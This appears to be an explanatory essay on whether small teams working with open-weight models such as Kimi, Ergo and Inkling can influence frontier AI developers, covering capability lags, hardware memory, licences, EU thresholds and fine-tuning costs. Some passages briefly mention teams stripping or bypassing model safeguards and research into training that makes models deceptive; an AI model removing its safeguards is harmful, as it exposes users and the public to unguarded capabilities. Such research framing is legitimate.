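# Whether open-weight models let small actors shape AI without frontier-scale capital

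## The claim, the terms and what would count as influence

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though its developer usually doesn't release the training data. Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek's models are well-known examples. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude stay on their developers' servers, and outsiders can only send them requests and read the responses.

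Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hardly anyone else can raise the money to train such a model. Adapting an open-weight model can cost a few hundred dollars, which puts it within reach of small actors: individuals, university groups, nonprofits and young firms that can spend from a few dollars to a few million on computing. People in the field disagree about whether this cheap work ever changes what frontier developers do, or only helps those who do it without affecting how AI develops.

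### What a download contains

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with an input text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the numbers.

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct ones more likely. Pretraining at frontier scale is the part no small actor can afford. The result is a base model in the strict sense. It is fluent and full of information but bad at following instructions, because it has only learned to continue a text. Meta's LLaMA, which leaked to the public in March 2023, was one. People also use "base model" loosely for whatever model a team starts from, even a finished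 assistant.

Post-training covers all training done after pretraining. In fine-tuning, a team trains the model further on a chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way to fine-tune that freezes the original model and trains only some small added matrices. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

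A scaffold is ordinary software that calls the model, carries out the actions specified in its output (such as a web search or running code), returns the result and calls the model again, often keeping notes along the way. It doesn't change the model's parameters. Much of what people now think of as an AI agent is scaffold. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the OLMo family of open models, emphasizes this in *What comes next with open models* (Interconnects, 2026), which divides an AI system into weights, tools and a "harness" that joins them into a product. Closed developers own all of these parts and can fit them to one another, while someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights and has to find or build the rest.

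The download also usually lacks what a team would need to train the model again. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that add the training data and code, as OLMo does and EleutherAI's Pythia did before it. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since much of their data is public but not all. A team with only the weights can change a model and measure the effect, but it can't check what data the model was trained on or rerun the training with one thing changed.

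### The sceptical argument

The case against small actors goes like this:

1. Leading capability needs frontier-scale capital.
2. Whoever has leading capability sets AI's direction.
3. So work done without such capital does not matter.

The first step is true, and the spending involved keeps growing. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the companies' own figures for capital spending in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, for a total of as much as $740 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports a slightly lower total for the same four companies, more than $720 billion, which is nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

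The $740 billion in capital spending pays for data centres that also serve customers and rent out computing to other firms, so it is not the price of a model. But training one frontier model can still cost more than $1 billion, according to Shaastra, a magazine published by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing puts that expense at $8.945 billion for the first six months of 2026 alone. The same filing includes longer-term plans, which Forlini (2026) covers in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic's half-year bill works out at about $49 million a day, or $2 million an hour. A university group with $1 million for computing, a large budget for such a group, could cover that bill for half an hour.

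Open weights don't make pretraining cheaper, but they let people who didn't pay for it use the result. In his Interconnects essay, Lambert estimates that taking part well in open models costs billions of dollars, and he thinks very few businesses have a real financial reason to spend that much. Small actors therefore depend on developers who give their models away and could stop doing so.

Step two is looser. It could mean only that frontier developers have the most influence over how AI develops, which hardly anyone would deny. But to conclude "does not matter", the sceptic needs the much stronger claim that nobody else has any influence. A company can make the final decisions about what it builds and still use methods, tests and warnings from people it doesn't employ.

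Open weights let more people produce such things. Outsiders can mostly just prompt a closed model and study its replies, but with the weights they can also retrain the model, deliberately damage it, inspect its internal workings and measure the effect of each change. The developer has already paid for the initial training, which is the billion-dollar part of the work. Lambert estimates that the open models available for this are about 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones.

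Lambert also supplies a decent reply to this. He describes frontier development as "stacking medium to small wins, unlocked by infrastructure, across time". If he is right, progress comes from a long series of modest improvements, many of which take extensive infrastructure to find, and an outside result has to add something to what a large and well-equipped staff has already tried. He also notes that the valuable ingredients of recent progress, such as the simulated tasks on which developers train coding agents, are much easier to hide than a chatbot's answers were. These points suggest that outside influence could be rare, though still possible. Arguing over step two won't settle how rare it is, so we have to examine the record.

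The third step has a separate fault, because "does not matter" is a stronger claim than "does not change AI's direction". If a clinic fine-tunes a model into a working triage tool, that tool matters to the clinic regardless of what OpenAI does next.

### Who has said what

Sceptics like to quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. At an event in New Delhi in June 2023, Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google India, asked him how an Indian startup should approach building foundation models (large general-purpose models of the kind OpenAI trains). "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models," Altman answered, according to DailyAI's transcript. He added that such startups shouldn't try, and that it was their job to try anyway.

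People who quote the line tend to leave out what Altman wrote a few days later. He explained that he had been asked about competing with OpenAI on $10 million, which he thought was the wrong question. In his view "the right question is what a startup can do that's never been done before", and he had no doubt that Indian startups would contribute something new. He was endorsing step one and fairly plainly rejecting step three, and his position has stayed roughly the same. In February 2025, on another visit to India, he told an audience that he still thought staying at the frontier of pretrained models was expensive, though Storyboard18 also reported him as calling low-cost models doable. A year later he said that India could shape AI as well as build it. This is less of a sharp turn than *'India well positioned to lead and shape AI', says Sam Altman* (Padmanabhan, 2026) presents it as, because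 his 2023 answer was about training rival models, and a country can shape a technology in other ways.

The boldest statement on the other side was an internal Google memo that Fortune (2023) attributed to Luke Sernau, a senior engineer there. Sernau circulated it in early April 2023 under the title "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI." After it leaked, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on May 4 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, making clear that they disagreed with it. Sernau wrote that open-source developers were "doing things with $100 and 13B params" that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. He thought the barrier to experimenting had fallen to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop".

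Sernau's evidence was a burst of activity in the weeks after LLaMA leaked. A group from several universities trained a chatbot called Vicuna for $300 and reported that it nearly matched Google's Bard. A Berkeley team spent $100 on another, Koala, and in more than half of comparisons users either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. These results were weaker than they sounded, partly because the Vicuna comparison used GPT-4 as the judge, a method Sernau himself called suspect. Both projects were also built on LLaMA, so the $100 and $300 left out what Meta had spent to develop it.

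Sernau was disputing step one. He expected open models to "eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless the company changed its stance, and more than three years later they have not. Moonshot acknowledges that Kimi K3, its very large open-weight model from July 2026, has not matched the top closed models overall. But much of the memo doesn't depend on that forecast. Sernau also told his colleagues that Google's best hope was to learn from what people outside the company were doing, and pointed out that Meta could put the public's improvements to LLaMA straight into its own products. Both claims are about rich companies using outsiders' ideas, and both could be true even if those companies keep their lead.

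The third document, an open letter to Washington, is more recent and has far more signatories. Twenty-five companies and groups published it on July 24, 2026, amid reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, fronted it. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the three leading closed-model companies had not signed. Two of them, Google and OpenAI, signed over the weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories.

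The central claim of Microsoft's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is that startups, universities and public bodies "can build on advanced models without training one from scratch". The signatories don't dispute step one. They recommend keeping "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using cheaper, specialised models for everything else. The letter is thin evidence because, as EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) fairly points out, it makes arguments without reporting any actual savings. Some signatories also have an obvious stake, such as Nvidia, which sells chips to the people who run open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. In the company's statement, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities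 "a public good".

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Nearly everyone quoted here, except Sernau, grants that frontier development is expensive and that open models are useful. They leave open whether the useful work done with open models ever influences frontier development.

### Four outcomes

"Influence" is too vague a word to settle that. Suppose a small team does something good with an open-weight model. Any of these might follow:

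- (a) A frontier developer adopts the method, for instance a training technique or a way of building a scaffold.
- (b) A frontier developer changes what it tests or guards against, because outsiders built a better test or showed that a safeguard fails.
- (c) Competition changes what a frontier developer builds or charges.
- (d) People get something useful while frontier practice stays the same.

Sernau's advice to learn from outsiders was a forecast of (a). The signatories of the 2026 letter hope for (b) when they write that a broad community can find vulnerabilities in open models and develop safeguards, and for (c) when they write about rivalry driving down costs. But most of what they promise is (d), with factories, hospitals and classrooms running models suited to their own work. Lambert's favourite prospect is also (d). He wants small models that do one to three dull tasks extremely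 well, perhaps ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper than a frontier model, and that closed agents could call as tools.

Outcome (d) is valuable, and for many funders it will be reason enough to pay, but it isn't influence on the frontier. Almost any working model is useful to someone, so counting (d) as influence would make the sceptic's claim impossible to test. Outcome (d) can lead to (c) if so many customers move their routine work to cheap open models that a frontier developer cuts its prices or releases a small model of its own. The evidence for (c) then has to be the price cut or the release, because a large number of downloads doesn't show that a frontier developer responded.

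Harmful influence also counts. The letter's signatories admit that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. If a team strips the safeguards from an open model and this leads frontier developers to take new precautions, the team has achieved (b) just as much as one that publishes a careful test.

### Three questions to ask of each case

One test of influence is whether the uptake is documented. The best evidence comes from the developer itself, such as a technical report that credits the method, a safety document that lists the test, or a dated change in a price list. An employee's enthusiasm is much weaker evidence. Sernau urged Google to pay more attention to LoRA, which shows that one engineer was impressed but not whether anyone acted.

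Publication dates only partly show whether the outside work came first, because closed developers leave a lot unpublished. This secrecy hides cases where a company quietly adopted an outside idea, as well as cases where it already had the idea before outsiders published it. Researchers also carry ideas from one employer to another without leaving a citation. Sernau complained of a steady flow of senior researchers from Google to OpenAI.

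The hardest question to answer is whether the developer would probably have done it anyway, and the answer is usually a guess about timing. If a company would have reached the same method by itself a year later, the outsiders brought it forward by a year, which may matter a lot or very little depending on what happened in that year.

We can apply these questions to a case from the memo. Sernau recommended that Google publish the weights of its smaller models, and Google later released a family of them called Gemma, whose fourth generation Lambert lists under a permissive licence. The release is documented, but Google's reasons for it are not. The timing is consistent with influence, since the cheap LLaMA variants of spring 2023 came before Gemma. The case is weakest on the last question. By July 2023 Meta had followed LLaMA with Llama 2, so Google faced an open-weight rival with one of the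 largest budgets in the industry, and it might well have released Gemma even if nobody had ever fine-tuned a model on a laptop. The case is therefore a plausible example of open weights producing outcome (c), but poor evidence that the people with $100 had much to do with it.

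## Choosing an open-weight model to build on

A small team has to start from someone else's model, and its choice limits what it can do later. A frontier developer has little reason to adopt a training method if the only evidence that it works comes from a model far weaker than its own. But the stronger open models need expensive hardware, and most come with extra conditions.

### How far behind the open models are

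People usually compare open models with the frontier by their lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months, mostly because people measure different things.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. It measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed and K3.1 Pro was still the best open model. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest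 American open model, was 177 days behind.

Raschka gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, all earlier flagships. All of these are launch-day figures for strong releases, so they show open models at their best. They also exclude any models that closed developers were running privately.

The lag is longer when averaged over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch's index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

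Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag, 4.4 months, based on the longest tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one can manage a task of about 7 hours. Mozilla also finds that task length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued. However, that doubling time comes from a simplified fit and is a weak basis for a forecast.

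The longest estimate comes from a forum study of 17 benchmarks, done before Kimi K3 came out. For each benchmark, the study set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open one reached each threshold. Open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and by 8 to 10 months on private ones.

The most likely reasons for the difference are that public questions leak into training data and that developers who want a good launch chart train on tasks resembling the tests. Both are less likely when the questions are unpublished. Other biases may make the private gap look too large. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of those hosts serve open models with subtle faults. OpenAI has also had access to part of FrontierMath, a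 private mathematics test, which could have raised closed models' scores.

The figures Amazon (2026) published with its Ergo model show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and beat every closed model in the table, including Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On engineering tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training, K3.1 Pro scored 58.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. The gap was wider on a set of very long tasks, where K3.1 Pro scored 13.1 and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Amazon wrote these private tests and Ergo beats the open models on all of them, so its ranking of open models deserves some suspicion. But Amazon had no obvious motive to exaggerate how far Ergo trails Anthropic's models.

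The choice of model also depends on the kind of work. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building websites and interfaces). A joint British and American government evaluation that month (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found K3 significantly worse than the newest frontier models at cyberattack tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that it was six months behind the frontier overall, and at least four months behind.

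Scores from different months can also mislead, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index from one version to the next. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 60 on that index in August, tying with Kimi K3, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, the upgrade to K3, scored 47 in December, though it is unlikely to be a worse model. Raschka used the other index because of these changes to the tests.

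A team choosing a model can reasonably assume that the best open-weight models are three to six months behind the best closed ones on familiar kinds of task, and further behind on long or unfamiliar tasks. It will learn more from testing models on a few dozen unpublished problems from its own work than from any of these indices.

### Memory, and what "cheap" covers

A model has to fit in the memory of the cards that run it. Each parameter takes up a certain number of bits, often 16 during training, and developers commonly compress a finished model to 4, usually with some loss of quality. Since a byte is 8 bits, the sum is:

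memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 18 data-centre cards of the common 80-gigabyte size. A model with 32 billion parameters, also at 4 bits, needs 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good desktop graphics card with a little room to spare.

These figures are minimums. The actual K3 download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which takes 20 cards just to hold in memory. Running a model also takes memory for the text it is processing, and training one takes much more.

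Many of the large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion. This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different fraction. By the formula, Ergo should take 550 gigabytes, and its smallest official version takes 626. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Amazon Ergo* that this version needs at least eight Nvidia B200 cards, which are current data-centre hardware. In *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes for Z.ai's flagship and calls the hardware hurdle brutal.

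Small models avoid all this but are less capable. Mozilla found that the best available score drops by 10 index points if the model has to fit on one server, and by 23 if it has to fit on a single card, on the August scale, where the best open models scored about 60. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs on one 80-gigabyte card and gpt-oss-20b on a home computer with 16 gigabytes, but in tests described in EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models*, they gave made-up answers to 49% and 53% of questions respectively, compared with 16% for OpenAI's older closed model o1.

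The alternative is to rent. Seven hosting companies offered K3 on the day its weights came out, most of them at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Amazon charges $1 and $3 for Ergo. An experiment that reads 100 million tokens and writes 20 million would cost $600 on K3 and $160 on Ergo. Amazon says its engineering tasks cost an average of $1.41 each with Ergo, so a thousand would cost about $1,400, which a student could get a grant to cover.

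A serious drawback of renting by the token is that the team can't change the parameters or look inside the model, just as with a closed model. Some companies rent out training as well. Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, released its Inkling model in July mainly for people to fine-tune on its own paid platform, Tinker. This gives teams some of the control they would have with the weights, but on the platform owner's terms.

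Open-weight work is cheap when a team runs a small model on its own hardware or rents a large one through a service. Running and retraining a trillion-parameter model in-house is not cheap, even though the download is free.

### Licences

| Model | Size | Licence | Revenue limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion parameters; 1,400 GB at 4 bits | Moonshot's own | Hosting firms above $20 million in 12 months need a separate agreement |
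| Inkling (July 2026) | 975 billion; 488 GB | Apache 2.0 | None |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | At least 217 GB | Z.ai's own | Hosting firms above $10 billion a year need a security review |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | 816 billion; 408 GB | Meta's own | Separate agreement above $20 million a month |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 1.1 trillion; 550 GB | Amazon's own | Hosting firms above $20 million in 12 months need a separate agreement |

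Apache 2.0 and the similar MIT licence let anyone use, change and sell a model if they keep the licence notice. Inkling is the only model in the table with such a licence, but smaller models often have one too. gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 are under Apache 2.0, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, a companion to its flagship, under MIT.

The revenue limits mostly don't affect small actors. Moonshot's applies to companies that run "a Model as a Service business", meaning they sell others access to the model. Amazon's works the same way, and Cornelißen points out that a company can put Ergo in its own product without triggering the clause. However, the threshold counts all of a hosting company's revenue, and Interconnected, a technology blog, called $20 million a year "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

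Such clauses can still affect a small team by raising the price it pays to rent the model. Lambert explains them as a way for developers to negotiate a share of the hosts' revenue, and the hosts presumably pass some of that cost on to their customers. Most of the companies offering K3 charged exactly what Moonshot did, which is at least consistent with this.

Meta's limit is less clear because Lambert describes it in two ways. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) says it covers any company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its entire business. In his Harvard lecture five days later, Lambert listed it as a limit on companies that sell access. Meta also wants products to display "Built with Muse", though Lambert says almost no one complies with demands of this kind.

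For a research team, the restrictions on use matter more than the money. Amazon forbids users to reconstruct Ergo's training data or deliberately bypass its safeguards, so a team that set out to show that a safeguard fails would breach the licence. Altered versions were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, within a day of the release, so the ban clearly doesn't stop people, but a university's lawyers may take it more seriously. Meta's conditions extend to the text that Muse Spark Open produces, so it is unclear whether a team may train another model on that text. Amazon's licence has no rule on this.

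Courts have tested very little of this, and Lambert doubts that licences have so far decided which models people adopt. Still, a team that plans to attack a model's safeguards and publish the results might sensibly pick Inkling over a stronger model.

Licence terms also change within a model family. GLM-5.2 was under the MIT licence, but GLM-5.3 is not. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 added only an attribution requirement for very large businesses, and the clause on hosting companies was added with K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as available for independent deployment, but anyone planning to build a business on it should read the licence file for that exact version.

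### Pretrained checkpoint or finished assistant

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved at some point during training. Developers who release weights may publish the checkpoint from the end of pretraining (the base model in the strict sense), the finished assistant, or both.

A finished assistant suits most practical projects, since it already follows instructions and the team only has to add what is missing. But it has habits from post-training that the team can't trace. If researchers studying whether a certain kind of training makes models more deceptive start from an assistant, they can't tell whether a behaviour came from their own training or was already there in a weaker form. If they start from the pretrained checkpoint, they control all the training that follows.

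Developers of large models have sometimes published both a pretrained checkpoint and an instruction-tuned version, as DeepSeek did with V3 in December 2024 and Moonshot did with Kimi K2 in July 2025. The repository name usually includes "Base" for the pretrained checkpoint and either "Instruct" or no label for the instruction-tuned version.

In a press release, "base" does not reliably mean a pretrained model. Thinking Machines recommends Inkling as "a good open-weights base for customization", but the model that Willison (2026) tested in *Inkling*, by asking it to draw a pelican on a bicycle, was already a working assistant. Muse Spark Open is even further from a pretrained model, because Meta gave the open version extra safety training before releasing it. Teams that need a pretrained model are safest with the fully open families. Pythia and OLMo include the pretrained model and many checkpoints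 from during training, although both are far weaker than the models in the table.

In thezvi's judgement, K3's post-training is closer to the frontier than its pretraining. If so, the lag figures understate how far behind a developer would be when starting from the pretrained checkpoint, because they all describe finished assistants.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 also treat someone who modifies another company's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

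Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A third of that is about 1.9 × 10^24. If a card performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching that one-third threshold would take 1.3 million card-hours and cost about $2.7 million. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that compute.

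If a model's training compute is unknown and can't be estimated, the Commission instead uses a third of a fixed threshold. For the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which leaves plenty of room. For all others it is 10^23, and a third of that costs only about $46,000 on the same assumptions. A well-funded nonprofit could exceed that in a month. This is a reason to choose a model whose training compute has been published by its developer or by a group like Epoch AI. The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative and can revise its guidelines without new legislation, so a team close to the limit needs to check the current text.

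Separate duties apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, regardless of the amount of training. Amazon says it did not design or test Ergo for these uses, so whoever builds the product bears the risk.

### Depending on other people's billions

Small actors who build on open-weight models rely on developers who may release nothing next year. Even Cursor, a well-funded maker of coding tools, built on Kimi K2.5. How much this reliance matters depends on how likely the releases are to stop.

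There are signs that the supply of competitive open models could shrink. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most popular starting points for research, has not released the weights of its largest ones, Qwen3-Max and now Qwen4-Max. Meta, known for its open Llama models, released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, took moves like these, along with the tighter licences, as evidence that the supply was eroding. Growing capability has become another reason to delay releases. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become better than planned at finding security holes. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro before its release.

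Alderson was writing before the autumn, and his forecast looks less accurate now. Thinking Machines started releasing open-weight models in July, Meta returned to them in October with Muse Spark Open, and Amazon followed in December. More companies are releasing strong open-weight models at the end of 2026 than at the start, and more of them are American.

Their reasons are commercial and could change. Three days after Moonshot launched K3, it had to stop accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American (*China's open AI strategy is changing the race*) that releasing the weights lets a company like Moonshot use capacity that others have paid for. American export controls on advanced chips make that more attractive, so Moonshot would have less reason to release its weights if it could get all the chips it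 wanted.

Governments could also cut off access to Chinese models. By September 2026, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of a future ban's effect. An American team would have to switch from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Ergo, which would move its starting point from 93 to 177 days behind the frontier. Losing those 84 days would be annoying but hardly fatal. A ban before October would have been much worse, since by Lambert's count, without Meta's release and the startup Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have ranked above the best Western one.

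Another worry is that open models may depend on closed ones. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, which is a cheap way to gain some of its abilities. The blogger thezvi thinks K3 is "somewhat distilled" and probably better on benchmarks than in practice. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's poor results on the government cyber tests. Distillation would explain this pattern, because a model trained on another's answers should do best on the kinds of question those answers covered. But training hard for public benchmarks would explain it equally well, so the claim remains a plausible suspicion. If it is true, closed developers could lengthen open models' lag by getting better at blocking distillation, and small actors would depend on OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Moonshot.

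The best reply to the sceptic is that nobody can recall released weights. If every company stopped releasing weights tomorrow, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still work for everyone with a copy. The right to use a model is a little less secure than the copy itself. Google reserved the power to restrict use remotely in its terms for the first three generations of Gemma, and dropped those terms only with Gemma 4. Public money also pays for some models, such as one that a Swiss consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with all its data and code. Publicly funded models don't depend on anyone's commercial strategy, although no public project has come close to the frontier.

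But model weights become outdated faster than most research equipment. On Epoch AI's index, the DeepSeek-R1 of May 2025 scored 142 when OpenAI's o3 had 147. Eleven months later GPT-5.5 Pro had 159, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 17. Each score is uncertain by several points, but the gap clearly widened. If no better open model ever followed K3.1 Pro, its lag would pass 15 months by December 2027. A model that far behind would still be good enough, at least at first, for studying how a given kind of training changes behaviour. It would be a poor choice for finding out what the newest agents do when nobody is watching, and frontier developers have more reason to listen to outsiders about that.

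## Fine-tuning on examples: method, cost and limits

The simplest way for a team to change a model is to train it on examples of the behaviour they want. A clinic that wants a model to write up consultations would collect transcripts and the notes that good doctors wrote from them. Computing is now so cheap that its cost rarely decides whether such a project goes ahead. Good examples are harder to get, and models learn some things poorly from examples.

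### How the training works

As in pretraining, the software splits each example into tokens and runs them through the model, which gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. Teams usually count only the tokens in the answer, so that the clinic's model learns to write like its doctors rather than its patients.

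The software calculates how much a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of examples. The learning rate sets the size of these steps. Too many passes through the same examples make a model memorise them, so a team keeps some examples out of training and checks the loss on those.

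Updating every parameter takes a lot of memory even when the dataset is small, because the software has to store a gradient (the direction and size of the useful change) and usually two running averages for each parameter. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. If the three extra numbers are 32 bits each, they add 384 gigabytes, so the team needs at least six 80-gigabyte cards.

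### LoRA

LoRA avoids most of that memory. Nearly all of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses

W′ = W + BA

instead of W. (In practice a constant also scales BA.) Suppose W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, which makes 26.2 million entries. If B is 5,120 by 16 and A is 16 by 5,120, their product has the same shape as W, but the team trains only 2 × 5,120 × 16 = 163,840 numbers, or about 0.6% as many. The 16 is the rank, and a higher rank lets the addition store more. B starts out as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model.

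Hu and colleagues (2021) reported in *LoRA* that, on GPT-3, LoRA could cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and memory use by a factor of three. The saving in arithmetic is smaller. For an N by N matrix W, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to run the model forward, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers and N² to calculate the changes to W. LoRA skips the last N² but adds 6NR for its own matrices, where R is the rank. With the numbers above, LoRA takes 52.9 million multiplications per token, 67% of the 78.6 million needed for full fine-tuning.

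In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and his colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate each time. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, LoRA learned just as fast and reached the same loss. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than the added matrices could store, and it performed worse with large batches. It also did worse when they added matrices only to the attention layers, as Hu's team had recommended, and left out the layers that hold most of the parameters. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns that people often forget to raise it.

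Schulman's figures give a rough way to check whether a dataset will fit in a low-rank addition to a model. A network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising text takes about 1 bit per token. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a rank-1 addition has about 3 million parameters. A rank-16 addition therefore has about 48 million and can hold roughly 96 million bits. A dataset of 10 million tokens needs at most 10 million bits, so it would fit.

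Thinking Machines sells a service built on LoRA, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Baseten (2025), which also has a commercial interest, found much the same when it trained a model to write clinical notes. Ranks of 8 and above matched full fine-tuning even with 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind.

Even when the two methods score equally, they leave very different structures in the weight matrices, as Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. This needn't concern the clinic, but it matters to a team that studies how training changes a model's internal workings, because its findings from LoRA may not hold for a developer that trains all the parameters.

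### What a run costs

A standard rule gives the computing for a training run:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the sum of two operations per parameter for the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four for the backward pass. For mixture-of-experts models, the calculation includes only the parameters used for each token.

With 32 billion parameters and 10 million tokens, the total is 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP. A card that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second takes 4,800 seconds, or 1.3 hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $2.70, and LoRA would bring it below $2. Baseten's clinical examples averaged about 6,000 tokens, so 10 million tokens would cover around 1,700 consultations.

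Teams that don't want to manage GPUs can use Tinker, a platform Thinking Machines opened in October 2025. Users send their data and choose the training settings, and Tinker allocates the hardware and recovers from errors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Tinker charges by the token, and the prices below come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* as of mid-November 2026.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training price per million tokens | 10 million tokens |
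|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | $0.40 | $4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | $4.10 | $41 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32 billion | $4.84 | $48 |
| Inkling | 41 billion | $5.61 | $56 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | $32.00 | $320 |

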